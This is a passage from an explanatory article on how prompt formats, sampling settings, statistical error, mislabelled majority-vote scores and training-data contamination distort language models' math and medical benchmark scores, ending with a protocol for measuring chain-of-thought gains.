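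Answers extracted by Math-Verify, the better program, still need checking. Hugging Face's own list of corrected examples shows it extracting 4 from a boxed 41, which is either a typo or a remaining fault. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models, so its old scores still circulate without further corrections.

### Prompt format and worked examples

Adding or removing a chat template can change a score as much as moving to a new generation of models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on MATH-500 with and without a template, using greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token).

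| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 67.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 72.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 43.6 | 38.8 |

The template lowered the two base models' scores by more than 20 points each but made almost no difference to the instruction-tuned Qwen models, which had learned the format in training. Prompt choice may therefore explain much of the 30-point gap between the starting accuracies that Yue et al. and Zeng et al. measured for Qwen2.5-7B.

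The template also affects how much a model seems to gain from further training. With the template, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scores 32 points higher than its base model. If each model gets the format that suits it best, the difference is 5 points.

The number and choice of worked examples can matter as much. Seßler, Rong and colleagues (2024) tried several prompts on Llama 3 70B in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Math Reasoning Tasks*. They report pass@3 scores, which are not comparable with ordinary accuracy.

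| Prompt | GSM8K | AQuA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | 81 | 26 | 19 |
| Few-shot CoT, standard examples | 87 | 60 | 41 |
| Few-shot CoT, automatically chosen examples | 92 | 79 | 49 |

AQuA has five options per question, so three independent blind guesses would include the right answer 49% of the time. A score of 26% suggests that many of the zero-shot replies had no readable answer, much like those of the small models that Hsiao and Dutta tested. Seßler and colleagues concluded that large models can solve such problems whatever the prompt. Their results support this for GPT-4o, which scored 81% to 87% on AQuA with the same three prompts, but not for Llama.

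### A majority vote listed as accuracy

Some scores are correct but have the wrong label. Touvron and colleagues published two results for LLaMA-65B on each mathematics benchmark:

| Benchmark | One answer per question | Majority vote | Answers per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50.9 | 69.7 | 100 |
| MATH | 10.6 | 20.5 | 256 |

The *LLaMA-65B* page on Codesota, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 69.7% and 20.5% simply as "accuracy". With one answer per question, LLaMA-65B was almost 16 points behind code-davinci-002, but a reader who compared the 69.7% with the 66.6% for code-davinci-002 in Chain-of-Thought Hub would conclude that the open model was ahead.

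The same mistake would inflate the measured gain from CoT. Direct answering usually produces one answer per question, so subtracting its score from the 69.7% voting score would count 18.8 points from voting as a gain from the written steps.

### How far chance can move a score

Even a correctly labelled score has a margin of error. For a single run with accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Beyond Benchmarks* uses a 95% margin, which is about twice as large. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9.1 points for AIME and 1.4 points for GSM8K, so the 95% range for an AIME score of 50% from one run is 32% to 68%.

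Repeating the test helps less than it might seem. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly, and R the number of runs. The squared standard error then has two parts:

SE² = [variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R] / n

The first part comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and more runs don't reduce it. The second comes from the random draws of tokens and shrinks with more runs. Suppose a model always solves the same 15 AIME problems and never solves the other 15. Every run then gives 50%, but the standard error is still 9.1 points, because a different set of 30 problems might have suited the model better or worse. If the model instead has a 50% chance on every problem, ten runs reduce the error to 2.9 points. *Beyond Benchmarks* makes this assumption when it counts four runs of AIME as 120 independent solutions, so its margins are probably too narrow for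 any claim about contest problems in general.

Real models fall between these extremes. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 ten times on the 2024 AIME. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The simple formula gives 8.3 points at that accuracy, so random variation between runs accounts for about a third of the variance and the choice of questions for the rest. After ten runs, the average is accurate to about 1.5 points for those 30 problems, but only to about 7 points for contest problems of the same kind.

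### Seeds, settings and hardware

Hochlehnert and colleagues also changed one testing condition at a time for small open reasoning models. These are the largest differences they report:

| What changed | Largest difference, points |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens from the draw | 8 |
| Computer cluster | 8 |
| Testing program | 4.5 |

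Higher temperatures usually improved accuracy but made the runs vary more. The 8-point gap between clusters is the least expected result, since the models and settings were the same. Different graphics processors and software can round numbers slightly differently, and over thousands of tokens a tiny difference can change one word and then the solution. Some of the gap must also be chance. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, the best and worst of five clusters would typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone.

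Developers rarely test under the same conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 21 open reasoning models with reported temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and token limits from 3,000 to 32,768. Some developers averaged scores over 64 runs, while others reported a single run.

Several published improvements disappeared when the models were tested under the same conditions. The table lists models that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning, each below its starting model.

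| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| – Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| – II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| – DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| – Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| – LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Among the models trained from the distilled model, only DeepScaleR improved reliably across the benchmarks.

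LIMR scored 10 points higher than its base model on the 2024 contest but a point lower on the 2025 one. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the training or the choice of model version favoured the older test. They also cite the lower 2025 scores of such models, but this is weaker evidence because nearly every model did worse on the 2025 problems. OpenR1, for example, which was trained by distillation, fell from 48.3% to 35.5%. The comparison between LIMR and its base model is also uncertain, because accuracies near 8% leave a lot of room for chance.

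### Newly written school problems

A model can also overfit to an old test through contamination, when the test's questions or answers are in its training data. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on it. To measure the effect, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from language models (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

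A drop in accuracy on new questions means little if they are harder, so the team at Scale AI, a data company, matched its new GSM1k problems to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers. The team also showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked them to pick the odd one out. People were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k.

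The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on them, while the leading closed models of the time did about equally well on both sets. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between the two sets is 1.6 points, so one model could drop 2 or 3 points by chance. A drop in nearly every model of a family is hard to explain by chance.

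Overfitted models could still reason. Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft, scored 6 points lower on the new problems, which it could not have memorised, but still solved more than half of them.

Contamination did not explain every drop in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions, as a sign of whether it had been trained on them. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models lost almost none, although their developers reported that the training data included a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on its test questions, for example by collecting training problems that resemble them or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best.

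Another approach is to vary existing questions, as Srivastava and colleagues did for MATH in 2024 by turning problems into templates and filling in new numbers. Zhang and colleagues object that such variants cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, among studies in which even leading models answered unreliably after small changes to the questions. By then the best open models were already solving over 90% of GSM8K, and concern about contamination was moving to competition problems.

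### Questions completed from memory

In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested for contamination more directly by giving models only the first part of a benchmark problem and letting them continue. When the prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different problem about divisors.

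The table shows how often three base models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly when given the first 60% of it. LiveMathBench is a set of problems from May 2025, after the release of all three models.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
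| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on the newer LiveMathBench. It must have seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training, because a model that could simply guess how a question ends would have done about as well on the new problems as on the old ones.

The next generation, Qwen3, had the same problem. Qwen3-14B-Base completed the text of 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems, and the finished Qwen3-14B completed 7.4%. However, further training may have made the model less likely to continue a text while leaving the memorized answers intact. For Qwen models, AIME 2025 is therefore a safer basis than MATH-500 for comparing accuracy with reasoning on and off.

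Contamination can hide part of the CoT gain, but it could also increase the gain, because a model that has memorised a whole solution might reach the answer only by writing it out. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen often reproduced coherent solutions along with the answers. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Random rewards

Wu and colleagues were trying to explain a strange result by Rulin Shao and colleagues, who had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning but rewarded it at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when only correct answers earned a reward. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

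Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so their effects should cancel out over many samples. Clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can move a token's probability, keeps them from cancelling completely. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a permitted range of 0.4 to 0.6. On average, random rewards push the probability back whenever it leaves this range. For a token at 0.85, the upper end would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the only push is upwards, when the probability falls below the range. As a result, the model becomes more certain of tokens it already preferred.

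On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues thought that Qwen tended to reason in the style of computer code, which works well on such problems. Wu and colleagues argued that it was recalling memorised answers.

Their own results suggest that much of the gain may simply have come from the model learning to handle the chat template. Before training, the template lowers the model's accuracy from 72.2% to 50.6%, a loss of 21.6 points. Training with random rewards brought accuracy back to about the level it had without the template, and the gain that Shao and colleagues reported is almost exactly the size of that loss.

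To test the memory explanation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. The answers were long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so they used a reward that also credits close answers. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, it is essentially

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

An answer of 8,500 earns about 0.495 when the correct answer is 8,586, because it is far off in absolute terms but only 1% off in relative terms.

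With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought little or no improvement. Rewarding wrong answers ruined the model's performance quickly. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 only because the model had memorised it.

This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because long sums differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation with an analysis of the layers inside Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead treats random rewards as mainly changing how varied a model's output is, and notes that the prompt format strongly affects Qwen's starting score. *Checking the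 Checkers* also describes work in which the effect of clipping was too small to explain the gains, and models outside the Qwen family improved too.

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that a model does not need to have memorised its training problems to improve when trained with random rewards. For *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers used random rewards to train a version of OLMo 2 on "questions" made of random tokens. When each "question" came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was sharply different. Because the model had no problems to recall during training, it was probably learning to apply an existing skill more reliably. The result does not show whether it had seen the test questions before.

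The mechanism is still in dispute, and there may be more than one. It is less controversial that a large rise on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning, especially in a Qwen model, can occur without any useful reward and is weak evidence of better reasoning.

### Medical questions rebuilt from their answer options

Contamination does not necessarily account for most of a high score. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this on medical exams in *From Small to Large* (September 2026). They showed twelve open and closed models only the answer options of 2,576 multiple-choice questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each attempt matched the original.

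The closed Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the weakest model 9.3%. Models that reconstructed more questions also scored higher on the exams. They may have memorised the questions, but a stronger model should also be better at working out a plausible question from distinctive answer options, such as four rare diseases.

Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could reconstruct with its accuracy on the others. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct when they saw the answer options, and 14.5 points higher when they answered without them. Even so, for every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly but could not reconstruct, at 56% to 71% of the total.

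If a model reconstructs 27% of the questions and scores 7.4 points higher on those, familiarity adds roughly 2 points to its overall multiple-choice score. This estimate could be too high, because some questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. It could also be too low, because a model may remember an answer even if it can't reproduce the question.

Removing the answer options made much more difference, lowering average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of what looks like medical knowledge on these tests is the ability to recognise or eliminate options.

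### A protocol for measuring the CoT gain

No published study of open models avoids all these problems. The following procedure builds on the recommendations of Hochlehnert and colleagues and adds what a comparison of CoT gains needs:

1. Test the same parameters on the same computer with direct answering and with a chain of thought. If the model has a reasoning switch, test short visible steps and long reasoning as separate conditions. Read some of the direct answers to make sure they contain no steps.
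2. Choose the prompt for each condition on separate practice questions. Try it with and without the chat template, and with and without worked examples. Then keep the best version for the whole test.
3. Ask for the final answer in the same form in every condition, and score it with a program that recognises equivalent expressions. Read about 100 outputs marked wrong in each condition, and report how many had no readable answer.
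4. Set a token limit that nearly all chains finish within, which for reasoning models may mean 32,768 tokens or more. Count unfinished answers as wrong and report their share.
5. Sample at least ten answers per question on small benchmarks and average their accuracy. Report majority votes and pass@k separately, with the number of samples.
6. Include questions written after the model's release, or generate new ones. For a model from late 2026, even AIME 2026 is too old to be safe.
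7. Calculate the gain question by question, and publish the outputs so that others can rescore them.

Comparing chain-of-thought and direct answers question by question gives a smaller and more accurate margin of error than treating the two scores as unrelated. For question i, let dᵢ be the share of correct answers with a chain of thought minus the share with direct answering. The chain-of-thought gain is the average of dᵢ over all n questions, and its standard error is the standard deviation of dᵢ divided by √n.

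Suppose a model answers each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once with reasoning steps and once without. It gets 200 questions right only with steps and 68 only without them. The gain in accuracy from the steps is (200 − 68)/1,319, or 10.0 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of up to 1.9 points.

On AIME, a model that gets nine problems right only with steps and three only without them has a gain of 20 points. The standard error is 11 points, so the 95% range is about −1 to 41. More runs would narrow this range somewhat, but getting a reliable estimate takes problems from several contests. To compare two models' gains, a tester can subtract one model's dᵢ from the other's for every question and apply the same calculation to the differences.
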